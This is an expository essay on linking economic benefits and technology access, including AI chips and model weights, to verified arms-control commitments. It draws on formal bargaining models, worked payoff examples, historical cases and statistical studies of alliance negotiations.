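# Tying Economic Benefits and Technology Access to Verified Security Commitments

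## What it means to tie economic benefits to security commitments

Issue linkage is the practice, between states, of making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another. In arms control it usually links an economic issue to a military one. One government offers trade, fuel or technology, another accepts a limit on its weapons, and the benefit continues only while evidence shows that the limit holds. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, traces economic inducements back to the Delian League, the alliance of Greek cities that Athens led in the fifth century BC, and lists modern examples with mixed results. The United States promised Egypt and Israel billions in aid to help bring about the Camp David accords, and between 1992 and 1994 it used disarmament funds to persuade Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. But Pakistan refused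 American aid that would have required it to forgo nuclear tests, and North Vietnam rejected President Lyndon Johnson's covert offer of massive aid for halting the war. In the 2020s the idea has spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where the benefits on offer would be advanced chips or the AI models themselves, and the two most important states are the United States and China.

An inducement is a benefit, such as lifting a sanction, that one state offers in return for another's security commitment. Drezner's definition is narrower than everyday usage. The benefit must improve on the status quo, and the sender must ask for something well defined in return. The Marshall Plan, which financed Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War, does not qualify because the United States attached no demands to it at the start. Nincic's *Getting What You Want* (2010) uses the term more broadly,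 to include benefits meant to reshape the other side's interests until direct exchanges become less necessary. Governments do pursue that slower aim, but inspectors could not certify that a country's interests had changed, so a deal that depends on proof needs the narrower kind of inducement.

### Linkage and its neighbours

Scholars use "linkage" to describe both how states negotiate and how they act. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, Poast (2013) defines it as a bargaining tactic in which negotiators take up two or more issues together in order to settle them together. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) uses the term when a state makes its course of action on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different area. Conconi (2018) includes both meanings in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*. She distinguishes negotiation linkage, where governments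 bargain over several subjects at once, from enforcement linkage, where they punish a breach on one subject through another. She also describes participation linkage, where they threaten sanctions on one subject to draw states into an agreement on another. Tying trade or technology to verified arms limits normally involves negotiation and enforcement linkage, because the parties strike one bargain across both subjects and then use its economic terms to enforce its military terms.

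A plain sanction also uses economic means for a political end, but it offers nothing. The two can be hard to distinguish. Baldwin argues in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that whether something is a reward or a punishment depends on what the recipient expected when the other side began trying to influence them. A $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200. In one of Baldwin's examples, two people are in a boat, and one rocks it and offers to stop if the other will row. Stopping works as a reward only because the rocker has already begun a punishment that can be withdrawn.

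A sanction with no stated terms for its removal is only a penalty, but the sender can offer relief as an inducement by naming the act that would end the sanction. Baldwin points out that a sender can believe it is using carrots while the recipient feels sticks. A government that regains trade it once had may well think it has received nothing. After some years of steady supply, a recipient also comes to count on it, and stopping the supply is then a punishment, however the original contract described it.

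Paying cash for a security commitment is a related practice. In 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from East Germany in return for a German payment, which Drezner puts at DM50 billion. Conconi notes that direct payments could in principle rescue many negotiations in which the parties have too little else to exchange, but that states rarely use them. Some scholars treat money as another linked issue, and the distinction hardly matters for aid paid yearly, because the donor can withhold the next year's money. A single payment, however, gives the payer no hold over what the recipient does next, because it creates no continuing relationship that the payer could interrupt.

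Linkage requires issues that governments could have settled in separate negotiations, so a trade within one subject does not count. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) gives the example of a treaty covering nuclear warheads on submarines, on land and on bombers. These are distinct items, but they are so similar that negotiators can easily substitute one for another, and trading them is ordinary bargaining over one subject. An exchange of AI chips for limits on AI development is close to a trade of this kind, since both halves concern the same technology. It still qualifies as linkage because governments already decide on chip exports without any agreement on AI limits, and they could negotiate AI limits without selling chips.

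### Agreed and imposed linkage

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkage proposals came from states trying to use their bargaining strength on one issue in negotiations over others. They also offered a second rationale, drawn from the economics of exchange. When two states each care more about a different issue, a package deal can leave both better off where separate talks would fail. Stein similarly distinguishes mutual linkage from coerced linkage and threat-induced linkage.

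Musgrave's leading case is an imposed linkage between allies. From 1969 to 1972 President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to restrict its textile exports to the United States. The United States still occupied the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa, and Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, got the restrictions by tying them to Okinawa's return. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and the United States had similar leverage over them, yet Nixon and Kissinger resisted every attempt to link trade and security there. The stronger side chose where to make the link. Japan could have refused, and in Musgrave's model a refusal leaves things as they were, so the pressure came from how badly Japan wanted Okinawa back.

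That explanation assumes a hierarchy in which one state sets the agenda, and it assumes that each side fully knows what the other wants. Musgrave defends the second assumption as reasonable among allies. Neither assumption fits rivals of comparable strength who hide their intentions from each other, so the Okinawa case is a poor guide to what Washington could extract from Beijing. Between such rivals, a linked deal has to benefit both sides.

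### What states offer, and whether they can take it back

The benefits that states have offered in these deals differ in how easily the sender can withdraw them and how much of their value the recipient keeps after withdrawal. Both properties strongly affect how a deal works.

| Benefit | How the sender can withdraw it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic recognition | By recalling ambassadors or breaking relations; governments rarely cancel recognition itself | Standing with other states, and treaties signed in the meantime |
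| Normal trade status (the ordinary, lower tariffs) | By law or decree, slowly where a legislature must vote | Past earnings and whatever they paid for |
| Sanctions relief | Quickly on paper | Money already released and goods already sold |
| Fuel and food aid | At the next shipment | Little, beyond the money the aid freed for other uses |
| Machinery and chips | By stopping new deliveries, parts and repairs | The equipment, until it wears out or falls behind |
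| Designs, know-how and copies of AI models | Not at all | Everything |

The legal form of a benefit is a poor guide to its value. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the lack of normal trade status had been more a symbol than a practical obstacle for the Soviet Union and China, the largest communist countries. Credit mattered more. Every Soviet order for a complete American factory came in the short period when Moscow could borrow from the US Export-Import Bank. Withdrawing a benefit also has little effect when the recipient can easily get it from another country. In 1977, West Germany and France together extended about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, compared with $945 million from the United States.

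An inducement that the sender can cut off at will is worth less to the recipient, which will offer less in return. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2014) warned that if Washington offered only limited relief, which Congress could reverse every six months, Tehran might respond with nuclear concessions that were just as limited and as easy to undo. The piece is advocacy, but its reasoning is sound. A state that pours concrete into a reactor gives up something for years, and it will hesitate to do so in exchange for a waiver that expires within months.

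Drezner observes that most political exchanges cannot be simultaneous, so at some point one party has what it wanted and must decide whether to deliver its own half. If the sender hands over a lasting benefit at the start, it has nothing left to withhold when the recipient makes that decision. Negotiators therefore pay attention to sequencing, the order in which the parties make their concessions, and to tranches, instalments of a benefit that the sender releases as the recipient completes stated steps.

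### The four parts of a deal

Any deal of this type has four parts: a commitment, a benefit, a test of compliance and a response to a breach. Conconi describes a civilian arrangement with all four. The European Union gives extra tariff cuts (the benefit) to vulnerable developing countries that have ratified a set of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment (the commitment). These countries must accept monitoring of how they apply the conventions (the test), and the Union can withdraw trade preferences from countries that violate certain conventions, such as the international ban on forced labour (the response). The Union grants and can end these benefits unilaterally, an arrangement that a rival great power would be unlikely to accept. The 2015 Iran deal put the same four parts into a negotiated text, with limits on uranium enrichment, sanctions relief, international inspection,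 and a "snapback" procedure to restore suspended sanctions quickly after a breach.

The commitment has to be something the recipient controls. When the Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in Lebanon, it dealt with Iranians who claimed influence over the militias holding the hostages. Washington could not see whether the Iranians pressed the militias, and as Drezner remarks, they could always say they had kept their word even if few hostages came home.

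Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitment. This is difficult because the evidence often concerns an effect with several possible causes. In August 1997 instruments picked up unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea, north of Russia, and the United States accused Moscow of a secret nuclear test. Russia denied it. Washington held to the charge for several months, until outside experts examined the data and determined that a nuclear blast could not have produced the readings. Drezner concludes that when the parties cannot observe actions directly, the recipient has a reason to cheat and the sender is tempted to allege cheating when there was none. Good verification therefore protects an honest recipient as well as the sender. Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling,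 who described the aim of surveillance between the superpowers as "grounds for confidence, evidence that confidence is justified."

Most of the world relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, for this evidence about nuclear material. The IAEA applies safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what it holds and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The agency also helps its members with civilian uses of nuclear technology, so it helps supply benefits as well as check commitments. It has little power to punish violations. If its board of governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the board reports the matter to the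 United Nations Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

The economic and security halves of a linked deal fit together worst in the response to a breach, because the penalty is economic and the breach is military. Lipson, building on the political scientist Robert Jervis, thinks cooperation is easiest when a state loses little from being cheated once but a great deal if cooperation collapses, and finds such conditions more often in economic affairs than in military ones. If a recipient secretly builds a weapon, cutting off trade saves the sender some money but does not remove the weapon. The penalty can deter only if the recipient expects early discovery and values the benefit more than what it would gain by cheating. Early discovery depends on the test of compliance, and the value of the benefit depends partly on whether anyone else will supply it.

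### Export licences, AI chips and model weights

Governments usually control access to technology through export licences, which give permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. Officials can refuse a licence or attach terms, such as a ban on resale or military use. They may also require end-use checks, which are visits or audits to see whether the item is where the buyer said it would be and is used as promised. Conditional access means that supply continues only while the recipient keeps such terms. The government that issues the licence has the most leverage before shipment. Afterwards, its leverage comes from what the buyer still needs, such as spare parts, software updates and the next generation of the product.

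AI chips suit this instrument unusually well. Training and running the most advanced AI models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips that developers install by the tens of thousands. Few companies can design the best chips, and fewer can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A handful of governments can therefore restrict the supply, and since 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. By the logic of Baldwin's boat, this requirement made chips something to bargain with, because the US government could now offer permission for a trade that hadn't needed it before.

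Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, fall in the last row of the table. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a developer that hands over the file permanently loses control of that copy. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells use of the model over the internet can cut off a customer within minutes. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, so nobody can offer those weights as an inducement.

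Both goods could help a state break its commitment more directly than fuel oil or tariff cuts could. OTA noted in 1979 that trade with a potential adversary will to some extent strengthen its military capability as well as its economy. The connection is closer with AI, because the chips that would reward a state for limiting its AI development are also what it would need to break the limit. Nuclear suppliers have faced the same problem, since a reactor sold for electricity also produces plutonium, so their records are more instructive here than the history of food aid.

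Several kinds of evidence bear on such deals, and none is sufficient alone. Formal models show what follows if states have certain aims and information, but not whether real governments meet those assumptions. Statistical studies look for patterns across many negotiations or sanctions. As Poast stresses, however, researchers have trouble even identifying the negotiations that failed, and governments choose when to offer a deal, so a high success rate may only reflect easy cases. Case histories establish the order of events and the reasons people gave, and a single case can be a counterexample to a general rule. Martin (2002), in *Rewarding North Korea*, uses the 1994 American agreement with Pyongyang to challenge the claim that adversaries are unlikely to use rewards with one another, though part of Martin's explanation lies in circumstances peculiar to the Korean peninsula. Records of reactors,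 computers and satellite launches supplied under monitoring are closest to the AI question, because they show what inspectors could check on real equipment in a rival's hands. For AI itself, the evidence consists of licensing decisions, technical studies and proposals. The technical studies can establish what a monitor could detect on a chip or in a data centre, but not whether Washington or Beijing would let the monitor in, which is a political question.

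## Formal models: when linking issues helps, and what verification adds

A formal model represents each state by a few quantities, such as what it gains from an agreement and what it would gain by breaking one, and can be used to find which agreements both sides would sign and keep. In models of issue linkage, combining economic and military issues can help in two ways. The package can attract a state that would lose from one half of it, and the prospect of losing both halves can deter a state from cheating on one. Verification matters mostly for deterrence, since an undetected breach brings no penalty.

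### Linkage as exchange

Suppose an arms limit is worth 5 to state A and −2 to state B, while a trade opening is worth −1 to A and 4 to B. B would refuse the arms limit alone and A would refuse the trade opening alone, but the two together leave A ahead by 4 and B ahead by 2. These figures illustrate the mutual gains from linking issues that Tollison and Willett described. Such gains matter most when A cannot easily pay B in cash.

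Negotiators also choose which issues to include. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how adding an issue changes the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. An extra issue can create or enlarge this zone. It can also let a strong party extract one-sided gains, or it can eliminate the zone. If A and B would each gain 2 from an arms limit, and A insists on adding a human rights clause that lowers B's payoff by 3, B will refuse the whole package.

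Adding an issue is especially useful when an even compromise on the original one is worth little to the parties. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, studies disputes in which half a concession is worth much less than half of the whole. In one illustration, a state gets a payoff of 1 from winning everything but only 0.25 from an even split. A dispute over a small island can fit this pattern. So can a dispute over a product ban, since a muddled compromise removes most of the ban's effect. Some weapons limits probably fit it too. Adding a second issue allows each side to get everything it wants on one of the two.

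Larger packages take more work to negotiate. Tollison and Willett emphasised this, as did Sebenius, according to Carraro and Marchiori (2004) in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*. Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, reports an argument by Horn and Mavroidis that shows why: if each of two agreements has four possible versions, negotiators who combine them face sixteen possible combinations.

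Stein, in *The Politics of Linkage*, used games with two players and two choices each to distinguish willing linkage from linkage under pressure. Mutual linkage suits situations in which states choosing independently would reach an outcome that both consider worse than an available alternative. In coerced linkage, a state would rather decide each issue on its merits but has to link them because of how the other will react. Threat-induced linkage resembles blackmail, and Stein notes that its credibility depends partly on whether the threatened act is reversible, as cutting off trade is and killing hostages is not. Sebenius pointed out that games with only two choices leave out matters of degree, which is a drawback here because most inducements vary in size.

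### Linkage as enforcement

No court can force a great power to keep an arms agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must find it worthwhile to comply. Economists usually study this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Cooperation can last when the players meet repeatedly, because a player who cheats today loses the gains from cooperating in later rounds.

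The linked version of this argument began with research on companies. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1990 that when firms collude in several markets at once, and their incentive to keep prices high is stronger than necessary in one market, they can use the excess to support collusion in another. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) builds on this result. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) applies the same reasoning to governments and calls the excess "slack enforcing power", the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) describes the same thing as a credibility surplus in one relationship that offsets a credibility deficit in another.

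Suppose, for example, that each state has a discount factor of 0.6, so a gain one period from now counts for 60 percent of the same gain today, a gain two periods from now for 36 percent, and so on. The same gain in every future period is then worth 1.5 times that gain today. Suppose also that cooperation ends for good if either state cheats.

| Agreement | Gain per period from cooperating | Value of all future gains | One-time gain from cheating | Does it hold? |
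|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms limit alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Trade alone | 4 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 6 | 9 | 7 | Yes |

When the arms and trade agreements are separate, a state that breaks the arms limit gains 5 and loses 3, so the limit fails. Cheating on trade would gain it 2 and lose it 6, so the trade agreement holds. When the two are linked, cheating on either ends both, so a cheating state may as well cheat on both. It would gain 7 but lose 9, so it complies with both agreements.

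The trade agreement in this example has more enforcement power than it needs. Governments have no such surplus if they have already opened their markets as far as their mutual threats will support. Limão finds that linking two independent policies in that case strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. He cites a 1992 laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason with a similar result. When players faced each other in two markets, cooperation rose in one and fell in the other.

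Linking two issues strengthens enforcement overall, rather than only shifting it between them, when cheating on both at once brings a smaller gain than the sum of the gains from cheating on each alone. It helps less when cheating on one issue increases the gain from cheating on the other, as is likely with trade in military-capable technology. If goods received under the trade agreement raised the gain from breaking the arms limit from 5 to 8, the combined gain from cheating would be 10 against a loss of 9, and the package would fail. Advanced AI chips offered in return for limits on AI would be goods of this kind.

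### Hidden cheating

So far the example has assumed that each state immediately sees what the other does. Trade violations are usually visible, but a state can hide a weapons programme. Let p be the probability that the other side detects hidden arms cheating. A state that cheats still gains 5 but now loses 9 only if it is detected, so it complies when 9p is at least 5, or when p is at least 5/9 (about 0.56).

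In this example, cooperation requires both linkage and inspection. The arms limit alone fails even if detection is certain, because the 3 at stake is less than the 5 gained by cheating, and the linked deal fails if the detection probability p is below 0.56. A bigger inducement can make up for weaker inspection. If trade were worth 6 per period instead of 4, the linked deal would put 12 at stake and p could fall to about 0.42.

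Access to another supplier has the opposite effect. If the recipient could replace a quarter of the lost trade elsewhere, it would have only 7.5 to lose, and the required p would rise to about 0.67. If it could replace half, it would have 6 to lose and 7 to gain from cheating openly on both subjects, so the package would collapse however good the inspectors were. A trade deal by itself would survive, since the recipient would still have 3 to lose and only 2 to gain.

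Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller condition. In their model one state may secretly invest in arms, and another monitors it and rewards restraint. The would-be cheater complies when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, λ the chance that one period's investment succeeds, τ the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment, and k the investment's cost. S is the total surplus the deal creates, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. λ also appears on the left because, in this model, a successful weapons programme reveals itself.

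A state that already knows how to build a weapon has a higher λ, so under this condition it needs closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power far more when the other side expects none.

They also conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This seems to contradict the worked example because the two make different assumptions about timing. Their model assumes short periods, so the monitoring state can react before the cheater gets far, while the worked example gives the cheater a full period's gain.

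Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, measures this directly as a detection lag, the time that passes before the other side can detect a breach or respond to it. In Fearon's model a state keeps an agreement if

rD ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, D the detection lag, a what it earns per unit of time while cheating, c its cost when cooperation has broken down, and z its share under the deal. A shorter lag makes compliance easier. So does a larger share, which is why one-sided agreements between equally powerful states are the hardest to enforce.

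If inspectors in the worked example could expose cheating in half the time, the cheater would collect about 2.5 before the arms limit ended and lose future gains worth about 3.4. The arms limit would therefore hold without being linked to trade. Faster inspections can thus partly replace an inducement.

### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never raise false alarms. Real monitors do, as the American accusation over the Kara Sea showed. Suppose that in the worked example the monitors wrongly report arms cheating in one period out of ten, and that any report ends the deal. Two honest states could then expect their agreement to last about ten periods. This makes the future of the deal worth less to them, so they have less to lose by cheating, and the required chance of detection rises from 0.56 to about 0.74. With false alarms in 11 percent of periods,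 the package fails even if the monitors catch every real violation, because each state would do better to cheat openly on both issues at once.

The parties could respond more mildly by suspending cooperation for three periods and then resuming it. A false alarm would then interrupt the deal without ending it. A violator would lose about 7.06, barely more than the 7 it could gain by cheating on everything. The suspension would therefore deter less, and p would have to be at least 0.71 even with no false alarms.

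Adding a second check is often a better remedy. Suppose a sensor catches 90 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of honest periods, and is followed by an independent inspection with the same error rates. If the parties act only when both agree, they detect 81 percent of violations and make false accusations in only 1 percent of honest periods. The deal would then need a p of about 0.57, which the two checks easily exceed. The true benefit would be smaller because real checks are rarely independent. A state that can fool the sensor may also know how to fool the inspectors.

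Errors do more harm when the response to suspected cheating is force. In a 2016 model by Bas and Coe, one state has imperfect information about another's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. Chance alone can then produce surprise proliferation, crises over suspected progress and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars.

### Inspection and military secrets

States often refuse the inspections a deal requires, and Coe and Vaynman's central argument explains why. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it, and may learn about the state's other forces. A deal therefore has to meet a transparency requirement, so that the monitoring state would probably detect cheating, and a security requirement, so that the monitoring state wouldn't prefer to exploit what it has learned. If satisfying the monitor takes more inspection than the inspected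 state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

How badly these requirements conflict depends on the item and the country. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are typically large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a weapon is small-scale work that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and disguise as conventional explosives testing. A country with a free press and civilian-owned sites risks less by admitting inspectors than one whose army runs the sites and protects the regime.

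The period between the world wars fits this account well. Britain resisted the inspections that comprehensive arms limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained inferior. The most successful agreement covered only the building of large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage instead of inspections. Coe and Vaynman studied three settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, and found the trade-off in all of them. They chose the settings for their variety, so their findings are better evidence that the trade-off can block a deal than of how often it does.

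Linkage can help with this problem in two ways. Suppose the state in the worked example could safely tolerate inspection only up to a p of 0.5. The original deal, which requires 0.56, would be impossible, but the deal with trade worth 6 per period, which requires 0.42, would be possible. Linkage also gives the monitoring state a reason not to misuse what its inspectors learn, because it would lose its own gains from trade.

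Civilian uses make inspection harder still. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian ones. The more alike the two uses are, the more intrusive inspectors must be to tell them apart. This is a serious difficulty for AI because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips.

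### Who moves first

The worked example also assumes that both states act at the same time, which is rarely possible in real exchanges. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that the party that moves first risks exploitation and must therefore trust the other. Each side can want the deal and still insist that the other go first, as the United States and North Korea have repeatedly done.

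Tranches reduce what either side can lose at one time. Suppose the recipient gains 100 from an inducement and loses 60 from the disarmament steps it takes in return. If the parties divide the exchange into ten equal rounds and the giver delivers first in each, it never risks more than a tenth of the inducement at once. After the first delivery, the recipient can give up 6 by taking its first step and expect a net gain of 4 in each of the nine remaining rounds, a total of 36.

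The problem is the last round, when the recipient has already received everything and would only lose 6 by taking the final step. A giver who foresees this won't deliver the last tranche, which removes the recipient's reason to complete the ninth round, and the same reasoning undoes each earlier round. The parties can avoid this unravelling if something valuable continues after the final tranche, such as trade worth more than 6 that the giver can still withdraw. Fearon adds that such last-period effects are fragile in theory, since they can disappear if the players don't know exactly when the last period will be.

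More tranches also mean more decisions about whether a step is complete. If inspectors misjudge 5 percent of completed steps, and their errors are independent, a recipient that completes all ten steps has only about a 60 percent chance of passing every check without a dispute. The best number of tranches depends on how easily inspectors can tell whether each step is complete. "Dismantle this reactor" is a better milestone than "cooperate fully" because it leaves less room for argument.

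Irreversible steps are the hardest to schedule because a side that takes one early loses its means of punishing the other. A recipient that has destroyed its weapons cannot use them to punish a giver that stops paying. The same problem faces a giver that hands over designs or AI model weights early to a recipient that then keeps its weapons. It helps to divide the step where possible, as when a state destroys a stockpile in batches. Otherwise the parties can try to pair one irreversible step with another, or postpone both until smaller exchanges have given each side some confidence in the other.

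The giver's promise thus needs support as much as the recipient's does. *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of a talk by the political scientist William Spaniel, describes a potential nuclear state that expects to lose its ability to build weapons. Its rival would like to promise long-term concessions but will renege once the state can no longer build weapons. The state foresees this, so it has reason to build them while it still can.

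A recipient can protect itself by keeping some ability to restart its programme, so that the giver has a reason to continue providing benefits. But that ability also raises λ in Coe and Vaynman's condition, so the giver will demand closer inspection. A deal that removed the ability entirely would be easy to verify, but the recipient would be unwise to sign it because it would lose that protection.

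Domestic law can also make a promise credible. In Spagnolo's model, governments can hand a policy to an independent agency, and this commitment is binding if parliament must debate and approve any change to the agency's mandate. By the same reasoning, an inducement that only a legislature can cancel would reassure the recipient more than one that depends on a president's signature, but it would weaken the giver's threat to respond quickly to a real breach.

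### Harder bargaining and wider breakdowns

So far, a long future has been treated as an advantage because it gives a cheater more to lose. Fearon shows that it can also delay agreement. Several deals are usually possible, and states disagree about which terms they prefer. Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition in which both sides hold out, despite the losses from having no deal, until one concedes. The longer the agreement will last, the more the better terms are worth, and the longer each side is willing to wait for them.

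Suppose two states are choosing between two deals, one giving the first state 70 percent of the gains and the other giving it 30 percent, and that going without a deal costs each state a tenth of the total gains per year. If neither concedes at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of five years when the states discount the future at 10 percent a year, and ten years when they discount it at 5 percent. The numbers are illustrative, and real negotiators have more than two options. Still, effective verification could make negotiations longer, because it makes the agreed terms more durable. In the model, states agree sooner when the gains from cooperation won't last as long, which is an argument for starting with a time-limited agreement.

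Fearon also argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect cheating to ruin any agreement, so serious talks occur mostly where verification looks manageable. He warns that observers who study only those talks may conclude that bargaining over terms is the main obstacle, and miss the many negotiations that poor verification kept from starting.

The penalty that makes linkage effective can also spread failure from one issue to another. In Lohmann's model, a defection in one relationship can trigger a breakdown in another, and under some conditions governments do better to keep the relationships separate. This applies to links between domestic and international politics too. Vaaßen describes a model by Van Long and colleagues (2022) in which two countries sign an agreement before they know how each part will turn out. If they pool two issues, a country that gets a bad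 result on one cannot leave that part and keep the other. Pooling is better than separate agreements only under three conditions. Vaaßen extends the model to shocks that hit both countries at once, such as a wave of protectionism, and finds that they make pooling even less attractive.

If arms cooperation and trade each have an independent 10 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, two separate agreements would each have a 90 percent chance of surviving the year. A package that ends when either part fails would have an 81 percent chance. Linkage is worth this added risk if the arms limit could not survive without it, but not if both parts would survive separately.

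With more than two countries, linkage can also discourage participation. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) analyses a rule under which countries can join a trade agreement only if they also join an environmental one. The rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade. When compliance is expensive, a country may prefer to stay out of both. Urpelainen similarly finds that linkage cannot leave either state worse off in a two-party negotiation, but that with more parties this is guaranteed only under certain conditions, such as a unanimity rule. This finding is more reassuring for a bargain between two rivals than for one that depends on many supplier states.

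### Does paying for restraint invite extortion?

An inducement may also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop, if states learn that a weapons programme brings offers. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, examines this with a model in which one state can build nuclear weapons at a cost and a rival can offer it concessions for abstaining. The rival makes concessions only when the other state would otherwise build. According to Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, Spaniel's short account of the model, the rival need concede nothing if its threat of preventive war is credible or if weapons would cost the other state too much.

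Surprisingly, a state that has accepted such an offer can have good reason to honour it. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* argues that the state receives a better outcome in every period and avoids the cost of building weapons. If it built them anyway, it would pay that cost to obtain concessions it was largely receiving already. Spaniel also finds that raising the cost of nuclear weapons often benefits both sides. Export controls and inducements can therefore work together, because controls make the weapons more expensive and inducements make them less necessary.

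Bas and Coe's 2018 model is less reassuring. In it, deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous because the state has more to give up, and the rival enforces it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme, which is close to extortion because the prospect of a deal prolongs the behaviour the deal is supposed to end.

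Drezner argues in *The trouble with carrots* that states that expect to be in conflict again are reluctant to offer inducements, because a concession now may strengthen an opponent later. For rivals, this concern may matter more than extortion, and it grows when the inducement has military value.

Bas and Coe's result implies that a giver should make its best offer early and give the recipient reason to doubt that a better one will follow. That doubt is hard to create, because the giver will be tempted to offer more once the recipient's weapon is nearly finished, whatever the giver said before. These models also include only two states, so they cannot show whether rewarding one country leads others to demand more.

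## Statistical studies of linkage, rewards and sanctions

According to the models, linking issues makes agreements easier to reach and gives states more to lose by breaking them. Poast (2012) tested this in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* by assembling a record of both failed and successful negotiations over European military alliances. Most other statistical studies test whether sanctions, rewards and civilian technology affect states' decisions to build nuclear weapons.

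### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Governments usually negotiate alliances and trade agreements separately, so a trade clause in an alliance treaty is good evidence of deliberate linkage. Poast used an existing database of treaty texts to find linkage in successful talks. For failed talks, he searched diplomatic histories and recorded any offers of trade cooperation or aid he could identify. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open those colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

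The full collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 produced an alliance. Poast compared negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, matching them on factors such as army size and whether the states were neighbours. Poast found that a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points from 1860 to 1945.

This effect is large, but only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, and some of those took place before 1860. The sources are also biased towards linkage, because an accepted offer appears in the treaty, while historians may never mention an offer made in talks that collapsed. When Poast allowed for such missing offers, the effect could be no larger than 23 points, which is the safer figure.

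Before 1860, offering trade seemed to lower the chance of agreement by 51 points, although this sample is even smaller. Free trade was not an accepted tool of European diplomacy until the Anglo-French treaty of 1860, and many governments had suspected that it mainly served Britain. The same inducement can evidently help or harm a negotiation, depending on whether the recipient wants it.

Poast tested whether linked treaties lasted by studying buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are especially likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer attacks by third parties than those in other alliances, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically. Poast reasons that if linkage can strengthen promises to these states, it should do so almost anywhere. That inference goes too far for arms control,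 where a breach is much easier to hide than an ally's failure to send its army. Allies willing to grant trade terms may also have already cared more about the buffer state.

Poast's later work, *Arguing about Alliances*, finds that talks fail when the participants' war plans are incompatible or when some of them have attractive alternatives to an agreement. A trade concession can compensate a state for a modest loss, but it does little to reconcile war plans that conflict.

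Studies of linkage outside alliances disagree. Musgrave cites work by Davis showing that linkage sped up the opening of agricultural markets, and work by Tomz that found little evidence that creditors forced governments to repay debts by threatening their trade. In newer research on the period since 1945, Williams examines foreign aid alongside non-aggression pacts, by far the most common kind of security treaty since the Cold War. Such data can show whether aid and pacts occur together, which is a weaker relationship than one in which aid stops when a pact is broken.

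### Threats that governments never carry out

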